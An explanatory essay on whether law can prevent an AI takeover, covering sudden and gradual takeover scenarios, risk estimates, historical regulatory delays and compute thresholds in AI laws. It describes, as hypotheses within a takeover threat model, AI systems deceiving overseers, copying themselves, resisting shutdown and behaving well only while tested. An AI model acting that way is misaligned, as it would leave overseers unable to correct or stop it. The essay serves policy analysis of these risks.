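# Can law and policy prevent an AI takeover, and will politicians act in time?

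## What an AI takeover would be, and what law can act on

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems would gain lasting control over important decisions, against human wishes or beyond human power to reverse. Researchers who worry about a takeover mostly have in mind software running in data centres, rather than the robot rulers of popular writing. They also speak of loss of control, which means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Losing control of one system for an hour might do little harm, but a takeover would reach much further and be permanent.

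Until recently, mainly specialists worried about an AI takeover. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* recounts. The wider public took notice in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

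### Sudden and gradual takeover

In a sudden takeover, an AI system escapes its developer's control and acts against people, perhaps after behaving well for a long time. It might deceive its overseers, copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down. This is the older idea of a takeover, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites versions of it going back to 2008.

In a gradual takeover, people hand over work and decisions to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until they cannot take them back. This can happen without any AI escaping or having a hostile plan. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how it could happen. Its starting point is that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending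 makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without force.

If AI does the work, that dependence ends. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Votes and consumer choices would still count for a while, but companies that grew rich from AI could spend money to shape policy and public opinion, and firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to firms that did not. In the milder version, people lose their influence but stay comfortable, while in the harsher one, AI operations outbid them for land and energy and they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence "effectively irreversible" and add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

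The prediction is weakest on politics, because voters whose incomes were shrinking would have strong reasons to use their votes while voting still had an effect. There is little history to check it against, since no society has yet stopped needing its people's labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* also finds that accounts of gradual takeover all assume uninterrupted technological progress, which a war, a crash or a deliberate halt could stop.

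A sudden takeover would involve a specific developer, model and date, while a gradual one would consist of millions of lawful transactions, so the two pose very different problems for lawmakers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) attributes gradual loss of control to many agents, with no single defining event, and concludes that much of the remedy is managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's material needs. Requiring safety tests before a model's release might catch a system prone to escape, but it would do almost nothing about people no longer being needed in the labour market.

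### The argument for the risk

The case for a sudden takeover depends on alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave as people intend. One of its best-known exponents is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined the company's board in September 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him at length. Put together with what other researchers say, the argument has six steps:

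1. Developers are automating AI research. If AI systems come to do most of it, each generation could speed up work on the next, and the result could be superintelligence: AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all kinds of thinking.
2. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system would have the objectives its developers intended.
3. A system with the wrong objective would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because almost any objective is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once someone has switched the system off.
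4. Tests might miss the fault. Researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, and a more capable system could behave well for as long as anyone was checking.
5. Competition would push developers to carry on regardless. Poor security makes delay harder still, since thieves could take a model that a careful company was holding back.
6. Once AI systems were much better than people at almost everything, people would have very little chance of regaining control.

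The conclusion follows only if all six steps hold. If each step has a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all six is about 53% (0.9^6). At 70% a step it is about 12%, and at 50% it is below 2%. People who differ only moderately about each step can therefore differ widely about the conclusion, which probably explains some of the spread in the estimates below. This calculation leaves out the gradual route, which needs neither a hidden objective nor a failed test.

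### The main doubt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the argument's assumption that ability turns into power by itself. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing without limit. But they argue that people and organisations decide how much authority a system gets, and tend to extend it only after the system has proved reliable in less important work. For example, if a robot broke traffic laws because its owner had told it to fetch paperclips quickly, it would soon be taken away for repair, long before anyone let it run a factory.

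Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is the slow spread of earlier technologies. Factories took nearly 40 years to draw large productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked. Hospitals became more cautious after a tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. They say developers can examine a system's internals, and the people around it can limit its access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. They take social harms such as inequality and the concentration of power very seriously but think these are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

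They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of striking the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or not, and further measurement settled which. Until research settles the question for misalignment, they want governments to avoid drastic measures that would do harm if the fear proved unfounded.

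The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that cautious hospitals are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, because the boldest users set the pace. While hospitals hesitated over official prediction tools, 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. More importantly, the first users of any new model are the AI companies, which face little regulation and need nobody's permission to use it for AI research. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, adds that slow early effects would not prove that later ones will be ordinary.

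This reply seriously weakens the argument from slow adoption, at least for the early steps towards a takeover, which could all happen inside one company. It weakens the claim about power less, because a very capable system in a laboratory would still have to get money, machines or the cooperation of people outside.

In November 2025 the two camps set out their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current system should have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decisions. They also wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and thought that a rapid rise in AI abilities in secret could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded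 that their framework would have failed if AI matching top humans at virtually everything came into use within a decade. They expect the need for real-world experience to prevent that, while their opponents expect automated research to overcome that need.

At that time both sides thought such AI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within twelve months at about one in three if nobody slows development. Mowshowitz wrote that progress had been faster than even those who predicted fast progress had expected.

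Other critics object to the whole discussion. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the assumptions behind existential risk and concluded that speculation about the worst case hinders regulation of harms AI already causes. Ball may be right about some companies' motives, but a company can profit from a true warning. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's objection is harder to dismiss, because legislatures have limited time.

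### Estimates of the risk

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, gave the figure that alarmed the public. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of human extinction, in a post quoted by Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* The estimate was his own, not the company's. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reported that he also called the risk from existing models "low". He said he feared models that might soon improve themselves.

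A month later, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher number in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He says the figure isn't precise and offers it as a sign that the most basic disputes remain open. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of predicting events, give the lowest numbers. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* lists their answers alongside those of AI experts in a 2022 tournament.

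| Who, and when | What the estimate covers | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% | Irving |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | Human extinction caused by AI | 10–20% | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Human extinction within a decade | Over 10% | Axios |
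| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Loss of control within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Mowshowitz |
| Median AI expert, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | Digital Watch |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Digital Watch |

These numbers measure different things over different periods, so an average of them would be misleading. The medians also don't show how widely forecasters disagreed. Answers in the 2022 tournament ranged from under one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, according to a reader's comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Track records don't settle whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. The two groups had done about equally well when the organisers checked 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's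 *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, in a survey from May and June 2026, both experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Such an event could be terrible and still leave people in charge, so this is a forecast of a lesser disaster than a takeover.

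Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a number. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been millions of them, they point out, but nobody has a comparable record, or a precise model, for AI catastrophe. That is a good reason not to use these figures in a cost-benefit formula, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent investigation and precautions.

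### What law can reach

Law can act on an AI system only through the people and things it depends on, because no court can fine the system or send it to prison. It can place duties on executives and engineers and protect those who report danger. It can require companies to hold licences, open their records or stop a project. Customs officers can hold chips at a border, inspectors can visit data centres, and utilities can disconnect them. Law can also regulate investment, insurance and contracts, such as those under which a cloud provider rents out computers or a government buys software.

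How much control each of these gives a regulator depends on the model and on who has it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was one in the autumn of 2025, though newer models have since overtaken it. Few companies can afford to build frontier models, so a regulator has only a few firms to watch.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A common way to estimate it is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and by the number of word fragments in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training on that scale occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks and is hard to hide. Narayanan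 and Kapoor warn that monitoring data centres will become less practical as the cost of training falls.

The same Llama model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published its trained parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can run it, and nobody can recall it. Governments can regulate such a model most effectively before publication. Afterwards, they can only pursue individual users or protect what those users might attack.

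Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without releasing it. Anthropic, for example, uses its own models in its work. A law that took effect only when a company sold a model would not cover internal deployment, where automated AI research would begin.

### Why the law has to act beforehand

Much safety law comes after an accident. Automated trading probably played a part in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers that halt trading. Cruise, a self-driving car company with a weak safety record, lost its licence and fell behind its rival Waymo. In both cases the damage was limited, investigators could find out who was responsible, and the authorities could still act.

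A takeover would remove all of these conditions. Even a disaster that left the courts working could cause more damage than a company could pay for. Axios reported that Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion when it sold shares to the public. Suppose a company of that value runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company cannot pay more than it has, so its expected loss is at most 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it a reason to spend up to $20 billion on removing a danger that would justify spending $1 trillion. A takeover would weaken that incentive further, because no court could collect anything. After a gradual takeover, there might not even be a defendant, since each step could have been legal.

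Punishment can still help if lawmakers apply it to conduct that comes before a takeover. A regulator can fine a company for skipping a test or hiding an incident while it is still possible to collect the fine. But lawmakers have to create those duties first, and legislatures often move more slowly than the technology they govern, a difficulty known as the pacing problem. Irving does not expect researchers to resolve their main disagreements until it is too late to change course. If that is right, a government that waits for consensus will act too late.

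Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can identify AI's risks well enough in advance to base regulation on forecasts. They prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb shocks and keep functioning, and they object to restricting people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject. But resilience also takes preparation, because hardened infrastructure and early warning systems have to be in place before a shock. The disagreement is therefore about which early measures are worth taking, and it is sharpest over licences and bans, which might contain a superintelligence but would also concentrate AI in fewer hands.

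Whether law will prevent an AI takeover depends on two separate questions. The first is whether any set of rules would prevent a takeover if governments adopted and enforced it. The second is whether governments will adopt and enforce such rules before developers build a system that nobody can control or people give up more control to AI than they can take back.

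## How early governments acted on earlier technologies

Governments have acted quickly on some earlier technologies and slowly on others. The United States had rules for gene splicing three years after scientists raised the alarm, but it took 48 years to limit the lead in petrol. Such cases are the best available test of the claim that politicians always react late, which people who expect governments to miss an AI takeover often make. As a general rule, the claim is false. The differences between the quick and slow cases are a better guide to AI than an average of the two.

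### Why governments tend to be late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018), because nobody knows what harm a new technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Politics also makes late control harder because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed around it by then.

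The pacing problem, a term that the legal scholar Gary Marchant did much to popularise, is that law changes more slowly than technology. When legislatures deadlock and courts and agencies slow down, some problems fall under outdated rules and others under no rules at all. Technology Liberation Front treats the dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem, but the two need different solutions. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would solve the pacing problem but still not know, early on, what to prohibit.

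Collingridge thought some control was possible despite his dilemma. He advised governments to keep several technical options open, to prefer decisions they could correct cheaply, and to avoid depending on a few very large installations. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his arguments, including those about ways around it.

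Elections give politicians another reason not to try. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters in each county. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. Their model controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, so they could test whether a county voted differently when federal spending there changed.

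Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, and overall an extra vote cost roughly $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, but a 1% increase, which cost about $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage in a single election cycle, or more than $7 for each dollar. Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 when they included later years and allowed for interest and for defences wearing out. That figure is an average, and the next dollar would probably prevent somewhat less damage if governments already pay for the most urgent projects. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government nevertheless spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

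Impatience doesn't explain the data well, because voters ignored even projects that the government began and finished within one presidential term. They rewarded money paid directly to individuals, but relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no votes. This is discouraging for AI safety, because preventing a takeover would not involve paying voters directly.

Later research gives more reason for hope. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which draws on a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that voters care more about preparedness than researchers had thought, while legislators typically assume that voters prefer relief. If so, part of the problem is that politicians misjudge their voters, which is easier to correct than voters' indifference. But Healy and Malhotra measured how people actually voted, and people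 can approve of a policy without changing their vote over it.

### Eight technologies compared

The best-known attempt to learn from past delays is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of 14 case histories first published in 2001. The agency asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators did or failed to do, what costs and benefits followed, and what lessons later decision-makers could draw. It wanted them to judge past officials by what people knew at the time.

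The table applies similar questions to eight technologies, including several the agency did not cover. For treaties, it gives the year countries agreed on the text. The lag is measured to the first binding rule, however weak.

| Technology | First credible warning | First binding rule | Lag | Harm in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1925: experts at a federal conference | 1973: national limits on lead content | 48 years | Much of an estimated loss of 824 million IQ points |
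| Asbestos (UK) | 1898: a factory inspector's report | 1931: dust controls in factories | 33 years | An unknown number of deaths from lung disease |
| Thalidomide (US law) | 1961: doctors link the drug to birth defects | 1962: stricter drug approval | 1 year | About 10,000 affected babies worldwide, most of them harmed before the warning |
| Recombinant DNA (US) | 1973: scientists' open letter | 1976: rules for federally funded research | 3 years | None known |
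| Nuclear weapons in space | 1957: first satellite | 1967: Outer Space Treaty | 10 years | No weapon known to be in orbit, though a 1962 nuclear test damaged satellites |
| Blinding laser weapons | 1986: Sweden and others raise the issue | 1995: international ban | 9 years | No widespread use |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1974: published calculations | 1977: US aerosol ban; 1987: Montreal Protocol | 3 and 13 years | Damage to the ozone layer, including the Antarctic hole |
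| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1945: scientists' warning of an arms race | 1968: Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 years | At least five nuclear-armed countries |

The dates involve judgement, and moving the starting point can completely change a verdict. For example, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might be unable to interfere with a machine whose purpose they had specified badly. Governments have had more than 60 years to act on AI since that warning, but three and a half since the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023.

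### The slow cases

Leaded petrol supports the complaint about politicians better than any other case. The warnings came at the start, so it does not fit Collingridge's dilemma. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after making the new additive at a plant in New Jersey. The following year the surgeon general called a conference to decide whether leaded petrol was a public health question (US Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a conference*, 1925). According to the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), many experts there warned of the likely damage to health, and an equally effective alcohol additive was available. Sales went ahead anyway, and for decades almost all the research came from the industry and scientists it paid.

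Leaded petrol was phased out partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers adopted to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970. In January 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered petrol stations to make unleaded petrol generally available so that the converters would work. That November it set falling limits on lead in all petrol, this time to protect health. EPA (1973) put the cost to the oil industry at less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. According to The Nation, Ethyl, which made the lead additive, had already sued the agency in 1972. It lost its challenge to the limits in 1976. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it in 2021, according to DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021). *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing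 Nationwide* cites earlier research for the estimate of 824 million lost IQ points, which covers the living US population.

In 1925, then, the government had the knowledge and an easy opportunity to act. According to the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume, quoted in the agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, a lack of political will was apparently a more important cause of delay across the volume's cases than a lack of trusted information.

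The history of asbestos shows that an early law can achieve little if it is narrow and rarely enforced. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* begins with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that the jagged dust was injuring workers. A government study in 1930 found lung scarring in a quarter of the 363 workers it examined, and in two thirds of those with 20 years or more in the job. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust controls in 1931, but brought only two prosecutions in the next 37 years. The rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, although the people who installed and used asbestos often faced greater danger.

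Collingridge's dilemma does apply to the cancers, which took decades to appear. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, emerges about 40 years after exposure on average, so researchers who studied workers in newly cleaned-up factories couldn't yet know whether the improvements had worked. Britain decided on a full ban only in 1998, when researchers expected past exposure to cause 250,000 to 400,000 more deaths in western Europe over 35 years. In June 2026 a US appeals court was still hearing challenges to a 2024 rule against the remaining uses of asbestos (Borst, 2026, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*).

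The historian Peter Bartrip objects to this kind of account in *Too little, too late*, arguing that hindsight has distorted histories of the early asbestos rules. He has a point about the dates, because the lag is one year if it is counted from the 1930 study. But in 1906 a doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked this story, though an official could have done so at the time with little effort and without knowing what came later.

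Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Doctors linked it to severe birth defects in late 1961, and its makers soon withdrew it in West Germany and Britain. It never went on general sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety. She could do so under a 1938 law that Congress passed after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. A few American babies were still affected, because the company had handed out samples to doctors.

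Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was struggling when a newspaper reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. The bill became law that October. It required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, they could start selling if the agency didn't object in time. After the same disaster, Britain took until 1968 to pass a comparable law, and West Germany took until 1976. The United States moved fastest partly because it already had a bill ready and an agency to strengthen. A serious but limited AI accident could lead to a law just as quickly if someone had already drafted one.

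### The early cases

The example AI researchers mention most often is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1973 scientists at a conference wrote an open letter warning that some of the new combinations might be dangerous. A year later the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked laboratories everywhere to pause certain experiments, and the laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match the safety precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk. They also proposed using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules in June 1976.

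Those rules applied only to researchers with federal funding. Congress considered bills to cover private companies but passed none. The pause held because few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and no company yet had a product to protect. Further research suggested that the danger was much smaller than scientists had feared, and the government relaxed the rules within a few years. One can read Asilomar as wise caution or as a false alarm. Either way, any excess caution did little harm, because officials could loosen the rules as they learned more, much as Collingridge recommended.

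The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans countries from placing nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted the ban, but neither badly needed these weapons. They could already destroy each other with missiles launched from the ground, which were cheaper and easier to control than bombs in orbit. The treaty does not ban those missiles, even though they pass through space.

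Countries also banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them on any scale. Sweden and others began to press for a ban in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross brought in doctors and military experts to describe what deliberate blinding would do to soldiers. The United States resisted a ban until it changed its policy in September 1995, and countries agreed on the text a month later. The ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept their range-finders and targeting lasers, which can also injure eyes.

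The ozone treaty is a more demanding precedent because it regulated an established industry. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had been used in refrigerators, and later in spray cans, for decades when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated in 1974 that they would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. According to the European Environment Agency, the United States acted against CFCs in aerosols in 1977, several years before most of Europe. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a few weeks before researchers announced strong evidence that CFCs were causing the hole.

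DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought earlier controls, but in 1986 it supported international limits, and it was well placed to sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries only to halve their consumption by the end of the century, but it restricted trade with countries that stayed out and provided for regular scientific reviews. Governments used those reviews to turn the cut into a phase-out. According to a UN estimate cited in a presentation from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), action since 1987 has avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

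### The failure to control the atom

Among earlier technologies, nuclear weapons had the stakes closest to AI's, and governments acted early but failed. In June 1945, before anyone had used the bomb, scientists who had worked on it warned that it would start an arms race. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act put nuclear materials under government ownership within a year of Hiroshima. A government can evidently pass domestic laws quickly when it sees a technology as a matter of national survival.

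Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations in June 1946. An authority would own or manage every dangerous step, from uranium mines to reactors, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the controls were working.

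The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, so that the United States would destroy its bombs before inspections began. It also refused to give up its veto. Either order left one side exposed. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have disarmed without knowing what Soviet laboratories were doing, and under the American order, the Soviet Union would have admitted inspectors while only the United States had the bomb. Joseph Stalin was also determined to have his own bomb, so better drafting might have made no difference. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

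The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was far less ambitious. It let five countries keep their weapons for the time being, and the others that joined agreed not to acquire any. The treaty has probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries down to nine. A similar partial success with AI might not be enough, because a single uncontrolled system could take over.

### How far to trust lists like this

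Collections of disasters exaggerate how often governments act too late. Suppose that governments receive 100 warnings of real dangers and act in time on 80. Those 80 leave little harm for historians to write about, while the other 20 become famous. A book about the famous cases would show governments failing every time. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that all its original cases were "false negatives", meaning hazards that officials had wrongly treated as harmless. Many of its authors had also taken part in the events they described, so they had expertise but had also taken a side. The table above is biased too, since it includes some cases because they are well-known successes.

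Such lists also omit warnings that were wrong. The agency invited industry representatives to suggest cases of needless regulation for its first volume, but found none of their suggestions suitable. For the second, Hansen and Tickner gathered 88 alleged examples, largely from critics of regulation, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They accepted only four: the 1976 US campaign against swine flu, and measures against saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. The science was still unsettled for another third, and governments had never regulated in response to others, such as the claim that a measles vaccine causes autism.

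The count of four false alarms in 88 cases depends heavily on the study's definition, so it supports acting early less strongly than it seems to. A case counted as a false alarm only if scientists had "high confidence" that the original danger was absent, and unresolved cases did not qualify. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study used questionable criteria and labelled highly uncertain risks as real. His objection matters especially for AI. If governments banned superintelligence and the ban held, nobody would ever find out whether it would have been dangerous, so the ban could never qualify as a false alarm, no matter how many medicines or how much growth were lost.

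These lists therefore can't show how often governments act in time. They can disprove claims about what governments always do, and readers can use them to compare the conditions under which governments acted.

### What early action had in common, and how AI compares

Four conditions recur in the early cases: a regulator had few producers to deal with, users had a substitute, someone could show the harm, and a leading country wanted action. The next table scores each case on these conditions at the time governments were deciding, with AI in the last row.

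| Case | Few producers | Substitute | Harm shown | Leading country in favour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Yes | Yes | In workers only | No | 48-year delay |
| Asbestos, 1898–1931 | No, counting users | Few | In workers only | Not until 1930 | 33-year delay, then weak enforcement |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Law within a year |
| Recombinant DNA, 1973–76 | Yes | Partly: weakened bacteria | No | Yes | Rules in 3 years |
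| Weapons in orbit, 1967 | Yes: two countries | Yes: missiles | Yes | Yes: both | Treaty |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Yes, from eye injuries | Yes, in the end | Treaty |
| CFCs, 1987 | Yes | Nearly ready | Largely | Yes | Treaty |
| Atomic bomb, 1946 | Yes: one country | No | Yes | Yes, but its rival refused | Failure |
| **Frontier AI, 2026** | **Yes, for now** | **Partly** | **Not for a takeover** | **Not for strict limits** | **Open** |

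AI's small number of producers is the feature that most favours regulation, although this advantage will shrink as training becomes cheaper and does not extend to open-weight models. It is also unreliable, because in 1925 essentially one American company made the additive in leaded petrol, and it used its position to defend the product.

Safer substitutes for general AI exist for some uses. A hospital can buy a system that only reads scans, and such a system is unlikely to take over anything. But a company trying to automate all office work, or AI research itself, wants a general system, and no safer product offers that generality. Carmakers gained from unleaded petrol, which suggests watching for an industry that would gain from safer AI, possibly insurers or the makers of specialised systems.

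The case for government action on AI is weakest on evidence of harm, since no AI takeover has harmed anyone. Governments can act on a hypothetical danger when most of the experts ask them to, as they did with recombinant DNA. But AI experts are much more divided than Berg's colleagues were, and many of them work for companies with a lot of money at stake.

Support from a leading country may matter most. Every success in the table had it, and leaded petrol did not. The cases are few and hand-picked, so this is only a strong hint. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, both treat AI as a source of wealth and military strength. Campaigners and researchers have proposed AI treaties, but neither country has yet led on AI as the United States did on ozone. The atomic bomb shows that support from one leading country is not enough when its main rival refuses to agree.

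The table doesn't show how much governments had to give up. Orbital bombs and blinding lasers were worth little to the countries that renounced them, and replacements for CFCs were on the way. In 1946 the Soviet Union would have had to give up the most powerful weapon in the world, and it refused. Limiting how capable AI systems can be would look much more like that sacrifice than like the others, particularly to a government that believed it was ahead or feared falling behind.

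Governments may also act too slowly. If Christiano is right that superintelligence could arrive within a year, even the three years the United States took to act on recombinant DNA could be too long. The EU's AI Act took slightly more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

Judging by this record, narrower agreements are more likely to work. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not binding, but like the space and laser treaties, it rejects something the governments involved did not want to do anyway.

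## Deciding which AI systems a law covers

Any AI law has to define which systems it covers. Drafters usually do this with a coverage threshold, the level of compute, cost, revenue or ability at which the law starts to apply. A threshold that is too low subjects ordinary businesses to rules meant for a handful of laboratories, but the law may exempt a system that later escapes control if the threshold is too high or measures the wrong thing.

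Lawmakers have tried four kinds of threshold: the compute used in training, the money spent or earned, the type of developer, and what the AI can do. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, includes useful criteria for comparing them. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the officials who review the law's definitions each year must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

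### Training compute

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both start from training compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the part of the AI Act that identifies the most powerful models, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 53's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

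Developers can find where a model falls with the usual estimate, six times parameters times tokens (word fragments). The six has a simple explanation. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ training tokens therefore needs

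6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is well above the EU's line but only about a third of California's. To reach California's line with the same number of parameters, the developer would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. A company can do this calculation before it starts training, and an inspector can roughly check it from the number of chips and how long they ran.

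Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. The formula also leaves out later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. SB 53 includes that compute in the total. If the developer in the example used another 7 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.06 × 10²⁶ would bring the model under California's law.

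### Money and the type of developer

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would make companies keep the means to shut their systems down, sets its thresholds in dollars instead. It would cover systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, if the operator offers the system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget expected few companies to reach the revenue figure, which should reassure businesses that only use AI.

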